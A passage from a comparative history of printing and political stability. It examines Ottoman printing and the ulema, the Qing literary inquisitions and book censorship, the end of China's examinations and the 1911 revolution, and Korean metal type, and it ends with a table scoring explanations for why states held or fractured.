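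Printers also had trouble with the script. Most Arabic letters join their neighbours and change shape depending on their position in a word, so a printer needs up to four versions of each, and they have to meet exactly. Some joins are missing in Müteferrika's later books because the type was wearing out. Readers who admired fine handwriting noticed the gaps. François de Tott, a French officer who knew Istanbul well, claimed that people despised the press because of its poor joins. Lithography, which German printers developed in the 1790s, solved the problem by letting a scribe write the page in greasy ink for transfer to a flat stone. The Ottomans did not print the Qur'an in Istanbul until 1871, when they used lithography. They printed it with movable type three years later.

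The script cannot be the whole explanation either, because woodblocks reproduce handwriting too. Egyptians had printed Arabic amulets from blocks in the Middle Ages, and whoever made the tax receipts of the 1690s could also print Arabic script this way. Yet nobody carved blocks for Ottoman schoolbooks, which again suggests that demand was low. An Ottoman student learned from a teacher who already had a copy, and the empire had no group of book buyers equivalent to China's examination candidates.

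Schwartz objects that asking why the Ottomans took so long to adopt printing assumes that Europe's path was the normal one. She has a point, since historians don't usually ask why Germans were so slow to adopt woodblocks. But for a comparison of states, it still matters whether the sultans suppressed printing or merely did without it.

### The ulema as printers

The ulema do not seem to have seen print as a threat. Some of them owned printed books long before 1727. A judge of Galata, the district across the harbour from old Istanbul, had a copy of the Roman Avicenna by about 1640. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) shows that the ulema later ran much of the trade. Two of the men who revived Müteferrika's press in the mid-eighteenth century were among the empire's highest judges. When the government founded an Imperial Press in 1797,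 mainly to produce textbooks, its first director was a professor from a religious college.

Before a text went to the typesetter, a corrector had to compare manuscripts and decide between different readings. A collator then checked the draft against the original, usually by reading it aloud. The work suited scholars' training, since they had done both jobs for centuries.

This is good evidence that the clergy were not united against the press. It is less informative about the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, since nearly all of it comes from a time when the state was already paying scholars to print. A group can also welcome a technology that later harms it. The German Church was the printers' best customer before the Reformation began in 1517.

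### The model without a ban

The model's bottom row fits the Ottoman evidence worst. No document shows a sultan suppressing Arabic printing, so there is little reason to think that γ was ever as low as −1. The middle row fits much better, because the permit of 1727 set the kind of limit it predicts. The permit allowed dictionaries, histories and science, but excluded the subjects on which the ulema's authority rested. Officials also continued to watch for religious books that might cause trouble. In 1719–20 a deputy judge in northern Syria was looking out for printed books from Europe, and in 1824 the government banned imported Bibles.

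The model can even explain the earlier centuries if θ* was small. Suppose that with so few readers, printing could have raised the surplus by only a tenth, so that θ* = 1.1. A ruler with γ = −0.7, who would have limited printing if the possible gain were large, now does best to allow it freely, but he gains less than 3 per cent by doing so. He has no reason to ban the press and hardly any to promote it, so if no printer comes forward, no press opens. This account fits the surviving documents better than suppression does. It also makes legitimacy much less important, because the small market explains most of the delay.

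The growth of printing after the rules were relaxed supports this reading. By Coşgel and colleagues' count, 33 books appeared in the eighteenth century. The government lifted the ban on religious subjects in 1802. In the ten years after 1831, six new presses opened and 278 books came out. In the next ten, thirteen more presses opened and 394 books came out. Only 22 per cent of the books from the first decade and 31 per cent from the second were religious. The other 490 or so were on subjects that had been legal since 1727, so the religious ban cannot have been what held printers back.

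Coşgel and colleagues partly blame the monopoly held by Müteferrika and his successors, and the number of new presses suggests that it mattered. The state had also become a much bigger customer, because it needed textbooks for the schools it was opening and the officers it was training.

### The gazette of 1831

Mahmud II, who ruled from 1808 to 1839, used print to strengthen his government. In 1826 he destroyed the Janissaries, who had overthrown several of his predecessors. Mehmed Esad Efendi, a religious scholar whose father had headed Istanbul's guild of booksellers, wrote a book defending the destruction of the Janissaries. In 1831 Mahmud made him the first director of the empire's official gazette, *Takvîm-i Vekâyi*.

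Esad submitted a draft of each issue to Mahmud. The sultan marked what he wanted cut or explained, and he complained that the language was too ornate. The newspaper also had Arabic and French editions. The French one, under Alexandre Blaque, a lawyer who had run newspapers in Izmir, presented the government's case to Europe. Esad detested Blaque and hinted to the sultan that he was embezzling the subscriptions. In the model's terms, γ had turned positive, since a member of the ulema was now using the press to defend the sultan's authority.

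Private newspapers followed in Turkish, Greek, Armenian, Arabic, Bulgarian and Judeo-Spanish. The government responded with its first general rules for the press. An 1857 code regulated opening presses and publishing books and newspapers, and the 1858 penal code allowed courts to close a press and to fine or imprison an editor for attacking the state.

Abdülhamid II, who became sultan in 1876, went much further. He suspended a new constitution after little more than a year, and his censors read newspapers before they were printed. Editors learned to avoid words such as "constitution", and when an assassin killed a foreign ruler, they had to report a natural death. But his critics could print abroad, as French Protestants had in Geneva. Ahmed Rıza published an opposition paper in Paris from 1895. Copies reached Istanbul through post offices that European powers ran in Ottoman cities and that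 the sultan's officials could not search. Arab journalists moved from Beirut to Cairo, which Britain had occupied in 1882.

The army ended this system in July 1908, when officers in Macedonia, many of them in touch with the exiles, forced Abdülhamid to restore the constitution. Editors stopped sending their pages to the censor, and hundreds of new titles appeared within a year.

### Printing and the new nations

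The political scientist Benedict Anderson argued in *Imagined Communities* (1983) that commercial printing helped create nations. Once publishers had sold all the Latin books they could, they turned to everyday languages. They could not afford a separate edition for each dialect, so they settled on a few standard forms that people from different regions could read. Newspaper readers knew that thousands of strangers were reading the same pages each morning, and began to think of them as their own people.

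The Bulgarians fit this account well. In the early nineteenth century they belonged to an Orthodox Church whose leaders spoke Greek, and educated Bulgarians often wrote in Greek. From the 1840s Bulgarian periodicals argued over how to spell the language and campaigned for a separate church. *Tsarigradski vestnik*, the best known of the early newspapers, came out in Istanbul, the imperial capital. In 1870 the sultan gave the Bulgarians their own church. This took a large part of the flock away from the Orthodox patriarch, who had long helped legitimate the sultan's rule by teaching Christians that God had put the sultan over them.

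Anatolia fits much less well. Many Armenians and Orthodox Christians there spoke Turkish as their first language. Publishers sold them Turkish books in Armenian or Greek letters, because they had learned those scripts from their churches. So they did not form one reading public with their Muslim neighbours, even though they shared a spoken language. Print hardened an existing religious division. When Greece and Turkey exchanged populations in 1923, they sorted people by religion, and many Christians who knew only Turkish had to leave for Greece.

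The clearest case of rulers taking nationalist print seriously predates all of these newspapers. In 1797 Rigas Velestinlis, a Greek writer living in Vienna, printed a revolutionary proclamation with a constitution for a republic to replace the sultan's rule. The Austrian police caught him on his way to Greece and handed him over to the Ottomans, who strangled him in Belgrade the following year. The patriarchate told its bishops to collect any copies of the constitution. A pamphlet printed in Istanbul in the patriarch of Jerusalem's name also assured Orthodox Christians that God had raised up the Ottomans to protect their faith. When the Greeks rebelled in 1821, the patriarch in Istanbul excommunicated them. The sultan hanged him anyway, and so lost most of the help the patriarch could have given the dynasty.

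The Ottoman Empire counts as fractured in the nineteenth century because of arrests, bans and printed replies like these. But print rarely decided whether a rebellion succeeded. The Serbs rose in 1804 because local Janissaries were murdering their leaders, and Ottoman troops crushed the revolt in 1813, after Russia had made peace with the sultan so that it could fight Napoleon. By 1827 an army from Egypt had recovered most of southern Greece for the sultan. Then British, French and Russian warships destroyed his fleet at Navarino, and a Russian invasion forced him to accept Greek independence.

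Bulgaria followed the same pattern. Exiles in Bucharest printed newspapers calling for revolution, but the rising of April 1876 collapsed within weeks. British print helped change the outcome. London newspapers extensively covered the killing of thousands of Bulgarian civilians, and a pamphlet about it by the former prime minister William Gladstone sold some 200,000 copies in a month. Britain had fought for the Ottomans against Russia in the 1850s, but no British government could easily do so now. Russia invaded in 1877. The peace settlement of 1878 gave Bulgaria self-government and recognised the independence of Serbia, Romania and Montenegro.

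Local readers had little to do with the loss of other territories. France took Tunisia in 1881, Britain took Egypt a year later, and Italy invaded Libya in 1911. The Albanians, who were mostly Muslim and many of whom served the sultan loyally, did not break away until 1912, when Serbia, Greece, Bulgaria and Montenegro were already overrunning Ottoman Europe. Abdülhamid's officials had tried for years to keep out Albanian books printed in Bucharest and Sofia. The books gave Albanian leaders a common written language and a programme, but the leaders declared independence that November because they feared being divided among their neighbours.

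Before 1914, most writers in the Arab provinces wanted more self-government within the empire. The revolt that Sharif Husayn of Mecca began in 1916 depended on British money and weapons, and most Arab soldiers stayed in the Ottoman army. British troops had occupied Baghdad, Jerusalem and Damascus by October 1918, when the government in Istanbul asked for an armistice. The sultan kept his office under Allied occupation until November 1922, when a rival Turkish assembly in Ankara, whose army had just defeated a Greek invasion, abolished it.

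## Qing China: censorship, the end of the examinations and the 1911 revolution

The Ottoman sultans ruled for most of their history with little printing in their own script, but the Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644, inherited one of the largest book trades in the world. Nearly all its readers were Han Chinese, the people the Manchus had just conquered, who made up more than nine-tenths of the population. Their Qing dynasty forced Han men to shave their foreheads and grow a Manchu plait, closed private academies and banned the kind of literary society that had flourished under the late Ming. It kept the examinations, which gave educated Han families a reason to serve it, but closely watched what they wrote.

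### Crimes of the pen

A literary inquisition was a prosecution for writing or saying something that the authorities considered disloyal. Xue and Koyama (2019), in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, use records of 86 cases between 1661 and 1788, excluding the trials of open rebels. Many cases grew out of private disputes. Somebody with a grudge took a suspicious text to the county magistrate, who could drop the matter or report it to the prefect. It might then go to the provincial governor and finally to the emperor, who decided every case himself. He also punished officials who had failed to report something he later thought important, so it was safer for them to over-report.

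Writers could not easily tell what would offend. The character for "clear" is also the name of the Qing dynasty. One man wrote that the clear wind could not read, and asked why it was turning the pages of his book. The authorities took this as a jibe at uncivilised Manchus and prosecuted him. Another man wrote about the clear wind and praised the bright moon, and the character for "bright" is also the name of the previous dynasty, the Ming. He escaped because the emperor changed his mind at the last moment, remarking that poets used these phrases all the time.

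Wang Xihou, a 64-year-old scholar, compiled a dictionary that commented on an earlier one commissioned by the grandfather of the Qianlong emperor, who ruled from 1735 to 1796. The provincial governor saw nothing wrong with it, but the emperor read it himself and decided that Wang was questioning the dynasty's right to rule. According to Xue and Koyama, he executed Wang and all his sons, enslaved 21 other relatives and nearly executed the governor. In 1774 officials punished two distant relatives of Qu Dajun, a Ming loyalist who had died in 1696, for owning his books, although one was a half-literate pedlar and the other could not read.

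Xue and Koyama explain these persecutions with a signalling model. Subjects know whether a dynasty is legitimate but not how strong it is, and they rebel if they believe it is both illegitimate and weak. To persecute people, officials must search houses, question witnesses and collect books, which is easier for a strong government than a weak one. A strong ruler whose dynasty lacks legitimacy therefore persecutes people to show his strength, because a weak ruler cannot easily copy him. The model fits the timing of the inquisitions, which peaked under Qianlong, when the empire was peaceful and powerful, and were given up by his weaker successors.

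Sasaki, by contrast, treats harsh censorship in France as a sign of a weak state. Enforcement partly explains the difference. French courts in Qianlong's time hardly ever imposed the death penalty for forbidden books, while Qianlong had enough officials to carry out his threats.

### The emperor's library

In 1772 Qianlong ordered his officials to assemble a Complete Library of Chinese learning. *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship* (Bai, Jia and Yang, 2024) describes how the project was also a search for forbidden books. Local officials collected books from families and sent them to an editorial office in the capital. More than 3,800 scholars worked on the library, which was finished in 1783. They included about 3,500 titles in full, indexed another 6,700 and banned about 3,100. Confiscating more books could improve an official's chances of promotion, so officials recruited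 local people to help and often looked for books that were not on the list of banned titles.

The censors were most interested in recent history, military strategy, religion and imperial decrees. They banned one book for its account of Ming history and another for describing battles against Qing troops. Most owners lost only the book, but in the worst cases the government executed authors, editors and publishers along with members of their families.

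Small publishers all over the country could print from woodblocks, so destroying every copy was hard, and 1,783 of the 3,102 banned titles still exist. The fear did more damage than the confiscations. Bai and colleagues sorted a catalogue of 161,007 Chinese books published between the 1660s and the 1940s into the fifty subjects that Chinese librarians had used for centuries. For each subject, they worked out what share of the books collected for the library had been banned. Heavily and lightly censored subjects had followed similar trends before 1773. From then until 1839, a subject whose banned share was 16 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 18 per cent fewer new titles and reprints.

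Books that did not resemble the banned ones also declined, so publishers seem to have avoided whole subjects. They also printed fewer works in the censored subjects by authors who had died before 1773, who could hardly have been censoring themselves. After 1840 the gap closed, most clearly in ports that foreign powers had forced open. The catalogue covers only books that survived, so part of the earlier decline may be due to frightened owners burning their copies. Publishers may also have moved. Wang (2024), in *The Formation and Evolution of Book Censorship in the Qing Dynasty*, finds that publishing declined around the major cities while remote centres such as Sibao began to grow.

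### Charities, trust and schooling

Xue and Koyama wanted to know whether the inquisitions also made people less willing to cooperate. They counted local charities, such as orphanages, soup kitchens and funds for burying the poor, which depended on people from different families working together. The government did not object to charities, so any decline should reflect people's caution rather than a ban.

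Inquisitions tended to happen in rich, well-educated prefectures, which had more charities to start with. Xue and Koyama therefore selected 109 prefectures with similar populations, geography and earlier examination success. About nineteen of them had a case. They then used a difference-in-differences method to compare prefectures after their first case with those that had not yet had one or never did.

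| Average number of charities by | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefectures with an inquisition | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Prefectures without one | 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

After adjusting for other differences, Xue and Koyama estimate that a first case left a prefecture with about one fewer charity, a reduction equal to 38 per cent of the average. People in these places kept founding charities, but more slowly than elsewhere. The estimate depends on few affected prefectures, so its margin of error is wide, running from almost no effect to about two fewer charities. The number of people from these prefectures who became well known for scholarship, art or science also fell, by 36 per cent among those aged 15 to 30.

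In modern surveys, people in the affected prefectures report less trust in others, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. More than two centuries of war and revolution separate the inquisitions from these surveys, so this correlation is much weaker evidence than the charity figures. If the inquisitions did make neighbours distrust one another, they helped the dynasty in one respect, by making revolts harder to organise.

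Ting Xu's *The Production and Circulation of Manuscripts* (2013) compares book production in China and Europe from 581 to 1840 and concludes that people's knowledge and skills (human capital) probably grew more slowly in China. Medieval.eu's summary of the research, *Medieval Manuscripts and Printed Books from China and Europe ca. 581–1840*, attributes this to centralised censorship, but the abstract of the 2013 version does not mention censorship.

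The comparison covers more than twelve centuries, and the great book hunt lasted little more than a decade, so it cannot explain any gap that opened earlier. Much of Europe also had severe censorship. The important difference may be that China's was, in Xu's word, "centralised". An author banned in one European state could look for a printer in another, but a Chinese author had nowhere comparable to go before the 1840s. Koyama and Xue (2015) provide more direct support in *The Literary Inquisition*, where they find that persecution reduced the number of men taking the examinations.

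### The Taiping rebellion

Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher from near Canton, failed the entry-level examination four times. In the 1830s a missionary's helper in the city gave him a set of Christian tracts. Liang Fa, a block-carver turned Protestant preacher, had written them and printed them from woodblocks. Hong had visions during an illness in 1837, and when he read the tracts closely in 1843, he concluded that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers, the Taiping, rebelled in 1851. They took Nanjing in 1853 and held it for eleven years, in a war that killed at least 20 million people by most estimates. In Nanjing they printed their own edition of the Bible from woodblocks and ran their own civil examinations on their religious texts.

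The regular army could not defeat them. Zeng Guofan, a senior official with a jinshi degree, raised a new army in his home province of Hunan. He chose many of his officers from local scholars and paid the troops largely out of new taxes on trade. In a proclamation of 1854, he called on educated men to defend the teachings of Confucius against a foreign religion. The government rewarded places that contributed to the war with extra examination quotas. Zeng's army recaptured Nanjing in 1864.

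China counts as fractured in these years because the war was long, the tracts shaped the rebels' beliefs, and Zeng publicly answered those beliefs. The dynasty survived largely because most of the examination elite fought for it, but it now relied on armies and taxes that provincial leaders controlled.

### Shanghai's new presses

Britain defeated China in 1842 and made it open Shanghai and four other ports to foreign trade. Foreigners later ran parts of Shanghai with their own police and courts. In 1872 Ernest Major, a British merchant, founded the Chinese-language newspaper *Shenbao* there. Jesuit missionaries brought lithography to the city in 1876. It reproduced handwriting, as it did in Istanbul. It was also cheaper than woodblock printing, according to Janku's *Review of 'Gutenberg in Shanghai'* (2005).

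In *Gutenberg in Shanghai*, the historian Christopher Reed argues that Chinese readers disliked the missionaries' metal type, accepted modern printing only when lithography could reproduce fine calligraphy, and returned to type when better fonts appeared around 1900. Wagner (2005), in another review of the book, is unconvinced. He notes that Major's firm had been selling hundreds of handsome books printed with metal type since 1873, and thinks Reed overlooked them because he relied on Chinese histories that left out foreign-owned firms. Wagner adds that officials happily read the *Peking Gazette*, even though its printers used crude woodblocks and the roughest paper. His examples are strong evidence against the idea that readers rejected type on principle, though lithography certainly spread fast.

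Lithography at first served the old examinations. *Production and Circulation of Lithographic-printed Examination Aids in the Late Qing Dynasty* (2013) describes how Shanghai publishers used it between 1880 and 1905 to print cheap, reduced-size commentaries and collections of successful essays. Reed dates the golden age of the city's lithographers to 1876–1905, according to the University of Chicago Press contents list (2004), so it ended in the year the government abolished the examinations. The trade continued after losing its best customers, the examination candidates, and Bryn Mawr College counts 149 lithographic printing shops and publishers in Shanghai in 1911.

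Newspapers were a more obvious threat to the dynasty, because foreign courts protected them, much as Geneva had protected printers who served French Protestants. In 1903 *Subao*, a newspaper in Shanghai's International Settlement, praised Zou Rong's pamphlet *The Revolutionary Army*, which called for the overthrow of the Manchus. It also printed an article by Zhang Binglin that called the emperor a clown. The government wanted to try both men itself and would probably have executed them, as Qianlong had executed Wang Xihou for much less. The foreign authorities refused to hand them over, and a court in the Settlement sentenced Zhang to three years in prison and Zou to two.

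Other critics published in Japan. The reformer Liang Qichao fled there in 1898, after the Empress Dowager Cixi ended a brief reform programme, and readers in China got his magazines through the treaty ports. History of Knowledge's *Affordable Civilization* describes reformers like him who thought the country's survival depended on translating and reading Western books. Liang wanted a constitutional monarchy, and from 1905 he argued in print with revolutionaries in Tokyo who wanted a republic, so the new press spread arguments for both saving the dynasty and overthrowing it.

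### The end of the examinations

In 1904 the court agreed to phase out the examinations over ten years. Japan then defeated Russia, and Chinese reformers gave much of the credit to Japanese schools. On 2 September 1905 Cixi abolished the examinations at every level. Her advisers expected families to invest in modern schools instead, but there were few of them, and commoners could rarely afford to send a son abroad. The government now gave men with foreign education titles equivalent to the old examination degrees, which mostly helped families that were already rich.

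Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, studied whether the loss of this route created revolutionaries. Every county had a fixed quota of entry-level passes, usually 8, 12, 15 or 20, and each prefecture had some extra passes to share among its counties. The government had changed the quotas only once since 1724, around the time of the Taiping war. Two counties could therefore have 15 passes each even if one had twice the other's population. Men in the smaller county had a better chance of passing under the old system and lost more when it ended.

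An earlier version of *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015) traces 1,277 members of six revolutionary organisations to their home prefectures and follows 262 prefectures from 1900 to 1906. In an average year, 16 per cent of prefectures produced at least one recruit. From 1905, a prefecture with about twice the quota per head became 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce a recruit, relative to its earlier record. There was no such difference before 1905. Quotas also did not predict where the Boxers, who were mostly landless peasants, had risen against foreigners around 1900. This suggests that high-quota prefectures were not simply more rebellious.

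Bai and Jia's model sets out the choice facing a commoner. He joins the revolution if

pλ(η₁ − η₀)(w₁ − w₀) > μ + ε

The chance of joining the elite is η₀ under the existing order and η₁ if the revolution succeeds, and w₁ − w₀ is the extra income it would bring. The share of other people taking part is p, and λ measures how easily they can organise. On the other side, μ is the cost that everyone faces and ε is the individual's own additional cost. Suppose that a revolution would give a man a 5 per cent chance of joining the elite. If his chance under the examinations was 4 per cent and abolition cuts it to 1, his possible gain from revolution rises from 1 point to 4. In a prefecture where the chance was only 1 per cent to begin with, abolition changes nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

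Recruitment might have risen in 1905 even if the examinations had not been abolished. Sun Yat-sen's Revolutionary Alliance, the largest revolutionary organisation, was founded in Tokyo that August, only weeks before the abolition, and supplied most of the year's recruits. Bai and Jia reply that quotas did not predict who joined in July and August but did predict who joined after 2 September. Two months is a short period for such a test, although it would be an odd coincidence if the Alliance had started recruiting in high-quota prefectures just then.

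Bai and Jia also use two instrumental variables: the number of small rivers in a prefecture, which influenced how many counties it had, and changes in examination results before 1425. Using both roughly doubles the estimate. Rivers raise the same worry here as in the study of pine and bamboo, but Bai and Jia exclude the major rivers and find no link between the small ones and the government's list of transport centres.

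*The Making of Bad Gentry* (2022) suggests that abolishing the examinations also damaged local government. Local elites collected surtaxes to pay for public works, and those hoping for higher degrees had a reason to stay honest, because officials could disqualify them for corruption. The paper finds that after abolition removed this incentive, protests against local elites increased more in prefectures where the examinations had offered better prospects.

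### Why the dynasty fell

On 9 October 1911 a bomb that revolutionaries were making in Hankou exploded by accident, and the police found their membership lists. Soldiers in nearby Wuchang mutinied the next day rather than wait for arrest. They belonged to the New Army, which the government had trained on Western lines after losing a war to Japan in 1895. One of them, Chen Xiaofen, recalled that 36 of the 96 men recruited with him in 1905 held examination degrees. The Literary Society, a revolutionary group in the army, had links to a local newspaper that officials had closed that summer after it called for upheaval. Within two months most provinces had declared independence, and the child emperor abdicated on 12 February 1912.

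The arrests and closures are enough to count China as fractured in 1911, but they do not show whether print, the end of the examinations, or military and fiscal failure mattered most. Bai and Jia's tests help answer part of that question.

| Possible influence | What Bai and Jia compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New print | Newspapers per head and early uprisings in 1911 | No significant link |
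| Loss of the examination route | Quotas per head and revolutionary recruits, before and after abolition | A clear increase after abolition |
| Loss of the examination route | Quotas per head and early uprisings in 1911 | About 5 points more likely where quotas were twice as high, but only borderline evidence |
| Foreign education | Students in Japan and revolutionary recruits | More recruits, but no change in 1905 |
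| Falling state revenue | Quotas per head and provincial taxes, before and after abolition | No significant link |

The newspaper test shows that the link between quotas and uprisings was not just a side effect of having more local papers. It does not rule out an effect of print, because it counts newspapers where they were published, and Shanghai papers and Tokyo magazines had readers across the country. Students in Japan may also have become revolutionaries partly through what they read there.

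Defeat is even harder to assess by comparing prefectures, which cannot capture the effect of a humiliation or a debt that weakened the government everywhere at once. After the Boxer rising, foreign powers imposed an indemnity of 450 million taels of silver, more than the government collected in a year. In 1911 the government took over provincial railway projects and borrowed abroad to build them, which enraged investors in Sichuan. It sent troops there from Hubei, where the Wuchang mutiny then broke out. Bai and Jia can show where abolition produced more revolutionaries, but not whether the dynasty would have survived without them.

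Defeat also contributed to the other two causes. It opened the ports where critics could publish, and Japan's victory over Russia persuaded the court to abolish the examinations. At most, therefore, the prefecture data show that losing the examination route worsened the position of an already weakened dynasty.

The Taiping rebellion shows that China, already weakened by foreign defeat, could fall into civil war without modern presses. The rebellion was far larger and bloodier than the revolution of 1911, and it began decades before mechanical printing spread in Shanghai. The Qing survived it with the examinations still in place and fell six years after abolishing them. But mechanical printing had spread in the meantime, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The rebels also had different aims. The Taiping attacked Confucianism, which gave scholars an urgent reason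 to fight them, whereas the republicans of 1911 threatened mainly the Manchus. In 1911 many members of the new provincial assemblies, most of whom held the old degrees, helped their provinces secede.

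## What separates the states that held from those that broke

Most of the states held together in some periods and broke in others, so the table compares periods as well as countries. The Qing dynasty, for example, governed China for more than two and a half centuries before the revolution of 1911. "Held" means only that the state did not fracture, for whatever reason, which is a weaker claim than "stabilised".

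| State and period | Technique | Who conferred legitimacy | Print's effect on that body | Reach of enforcement | Presses beyond the border | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song China, 960–1279 | Woodblock | Examinations | Helped | Limited | None that mattered | Stabilised |
| Ming China, 1368–1644 | Woodblock | Examinations | Mostly helped | Limited | None that mattered | Fell, but not through print |
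| Holy Roman Empire, 1517–55 | Type | Catholic Church | Harmed | Each ruler's own territory | In the next territory | Fractured |
| German princely states after 1618 | Type | Clergy, mostly under the prince | Helped | Good inside the territory | In the next territory | Held, with stronger princes |
| France, 1562–98 | Type | Catholic Church | Helped, but against the king | Weak | Geneva | Fractured |
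| France, 1667–1787 | Type | Catholic Church | Disputed | Good over printers, poor over smugglers | Switzerland, Netherlands | Held |
| France, 1788–89 | Type | Church, and parlements for taxes | Helped the parlements against the king | Failing | Switzerland, Netherlands | Fractured |
| England, 1557–1640 | Type | Parliament and bishops | Little harm | Good in London | Netherlands | Held |
| England, 1641–60 | Type | Parliament and bishops | Harmed the bishops, helped Parliament | Collapsed, then patchy | Netherlands | Fractured |
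| England after 1695 | Type | Parliament | Little harm | Trials after publication only | Netherlands | Held |
| Italy and Spain, 1520–1700 | Type | Catholic Church | Little harm | Strong in Spain, and in Italy after about 1550 | Geneva, Antwerp | Held |
| Netherlands, 1566–81 | Type | Catholic Church | Harmed | Harsh, but dependent on town magistrates | Emden | Fractured |
| Ottoman Empire to about 1800 | Hardly any in Arabic script | Ulema | Little | Rarely tried | Venice, Rome | Too little printing to judge |
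| Ottoman Empire, about 1800–1922 | Type, lithography | Ulema, and the patriarch for many Christians | Helped the ulema, harmed the patriarch | Leaky | Paris, Cairo, Bucharest | Fractured |
| Qing China, 1644–1850 | Woodblock | Examinations | Helped | Strong | None that mattered | Held |
| Qing China, 1851–64 | Woodblock | Examinations | Harmed in rebel areas | Weak in the south | Few | Fractured |
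| Qing China, 1905–12 | Type, lithography | Examinations until 1905 | Unclear | Weak in foreign settlements | Shanghai's settlements, Tokyo | Fractured |

If we leave out the early Ottoman period and count the Ming as having held, since print did not bring them down, the state held in eight periods and broke in eight. Guessing at random would classify about eight of the sixteen correctly, and the four usual explanations do slightly better.

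| Explanation | Prediction | Fits | Misses | Unclear | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique and script | Woodblock states hold, others break | 10 | 6 | 0 | Song China | England |
| Power to suppress | States that can police printers hold | 11 | 3 | 2 | Spain | England after 1695 |
| Legitimating agent | States break if print harms the agent | 10 | 2 | 4 | Germany | France, 1562–98 |
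| Divided jurisdiction | States break if critics can print next door | 10 | 6 | 0 | Holy Roman Empire, 1517–55 | Italy |

These scores depend on one-word judgements, and a historian could reasonably change two or three of them.

### Technique and presses abroad

Technique and divided jurisdiction have the same score because the two explanations fit, and fail to fit, exactly the same periods. Wherever printers used type, a government's critics could also get their work printed outside its reach, but they had no useful place to do so where printers used only woodblocks. We therefore can't tell from the seven cases alone which of the two mattered.

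Printing technology does not explain on its own why some states held and others broke. English printers used much the same wooden hand press throughout, but the country held in 1637, broke in 1642 and was holding again in 1700. All ten European periods involve movable type, and the state held in five and broke in five. Song China fits the technical explanation best, since carved blocks were ideal for reprinting a fixed syllabus, but the Taiping rebels also used woodblocks to print their Bible.

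Hippe (2015), in *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West*, makes the usual argument about divided jurisdiction, that European rulers could not control the press because they competed with one another and with the Church, whereas Ottoman and Korean rulers could. His evidence on the Ottomans is weak because he accepts the supposed 1485 ban on printing. The argument is strong for Germany, where Duke George could not stop Wittenberg's printers because the town was outside his territory.

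Italy also had many governments, and Venice hardly censored its printers in the 1520s and 1530s, yet no major Italian ruler left the Church. France survived for over a century while Dutch and Swiss presses supplied its readers. Foreign presses could get books into the country, but they could not protect readers there as the elector Frederick had protected Luther.

### Suppression and collapse

The power to suppress scores highest. Spain is the clearest example, because the crown acted before many Protestant books arrived, and no movement formed. The same royal family executed far more Protestants in the Netherlands than in Spain, and lost the northern half of the country.

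Much of the score comes from governments that lost control of printers because they were already losing control more generally. A king who could not pay his army could rarely inspect print shops effectively. Weak enforcement and collapse would therefore tend to appear together even if inspections made no difference. England is a better test, because its government gave up licensing in 1695 while it was otherwise in good order. Newspapers multiplied, but the state did not collapse.

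### Whom the agent answered to

The argument about legitimating agents works best in Germany, where it fits both the empire's split and the princes' later rise. Printers helped discredit a Church that the emperor relied on but did not control, and the empire split. A century later, printers were selling portraits of princes, many of whom supervised their own clergy, and the princes grew stronger.

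France in the Wars of Religion fits much less well. Print probably strengthened the Catholic Church there, and then the Sorbonne told the king's subjects to stop obeying him. In 1788 provincial printers supported the parlements in refusing the king his taxes. In England in 1641, pamphlets damaged the bishops, and Parliament's leaders used the press to take their quarrel with Charles I to the public.

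So it also matters whom the agent answered to. A Chinese emperor ran the examinations and a Lutheran prince supervised his pastors, so anything that raised the standing of these bodies helped the ruler too. The Sorbonne, the parlements and the English Parliament could all turn against the king, and print made it more damaging when they did. (The revenue model of the Ottoman sultans leaves this out, because its agents never change sides.)

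This version explains both French breakdowns, but not the Dutch revolt, where the Church stayed loyal to Philip II. It also doesn't explain the late Ottoman Empire. The sultan could appoint a religious scholar to edit his gazette and could hang a patriarch, but he still lost his provinces, largely to foreign armies. Because this version revises the original idea to fit cases the original got wrong, it needs testing on other cases.

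### Changes within one state

China and Germany differed in script, religion, tax system and neighbours, and any of these could explain their different outcomes. Most of these stay the same when a single state changes over a few decades, so England after 1641 and China after 1905 are better evidence than any comparison between countries.

England's licensing system failed or lapsed three times, in 1641, 1679 and 1695, but civil war followed only the first time. Suppression was weak each time, the presses were of the same kind throughout, and English critics could always print in the Netherlands, so none of these factors can explain the difference. By 1695, the relationship between the crown and Parliament had changed, because William III owed his throne to Parliament.

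The lapse of press licensing in 1679 complicates this, because Charles II was quarrelling with the Commons and yet no civil war followed. Unlike his father, he could afford to govern without them. A quarrel with the institution that legitimated the king's rule therefore seems to have been most dangerous when he was also short of money and soldiers.

In China, three of the four explanations already applied before 1905. Printers had lithography, and critics could publish in Shanghai's foreign settlements, where the government could not stop them. Yet revolutionary recruitment rose only after the examinations ended, and it rose most in the prefectures that lost the most places per head. This timing is good evidence that the agent mattered. But print had not destroyed the examinations, and Shanghai's lithographers had profited from them.

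Other factors complicate both comparisons. England also gained much higher taxes and a standing army between 1641 and 1695, and China had a huge foreign debt and a new army full of revolutionaries. Still, neither technique nor foreign presses explains what happened in England, where the outcome changed twice without anything else about the country having to change.

### Korea: metal type under the state

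The Chosŏn dynasty ruled Korea from 1392 to 1897. It chose officials through written examinations on the Chinese model and took up printing at once. According to Kornicki, it opened an Office for Books in its first year and a Type Casting Office in 1403. During the fifteenth century its craftsmen cast seventeen sets of metal type and carved four sets of wooden type.

In Korea, central officials used metal type for small, accurate editions. When many people needed a book, provincial offices carved woodblocks from the printed copies. Choi and Kim (2015), in *A Comparative Study on the Sociocultural Drivers in the Development of Printing*, report runs of 100 to 300 copies with metal type under King Sejong (1418–1450), and 300 to 1,000 with blocks. The government gave books away instead of selling them. The new dynasty was replacing Buddhism with Neo-Confucianism, the school of Zhu Xi, as the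 official doctrine, and needed texts to teach it. Choi and Kim object to treating Korean type as a failure because it caused no Reformation. Its sponsors wanted a stable dynasty with an agreed doctrine, and they largely got one, so Korea counts as stabilised.

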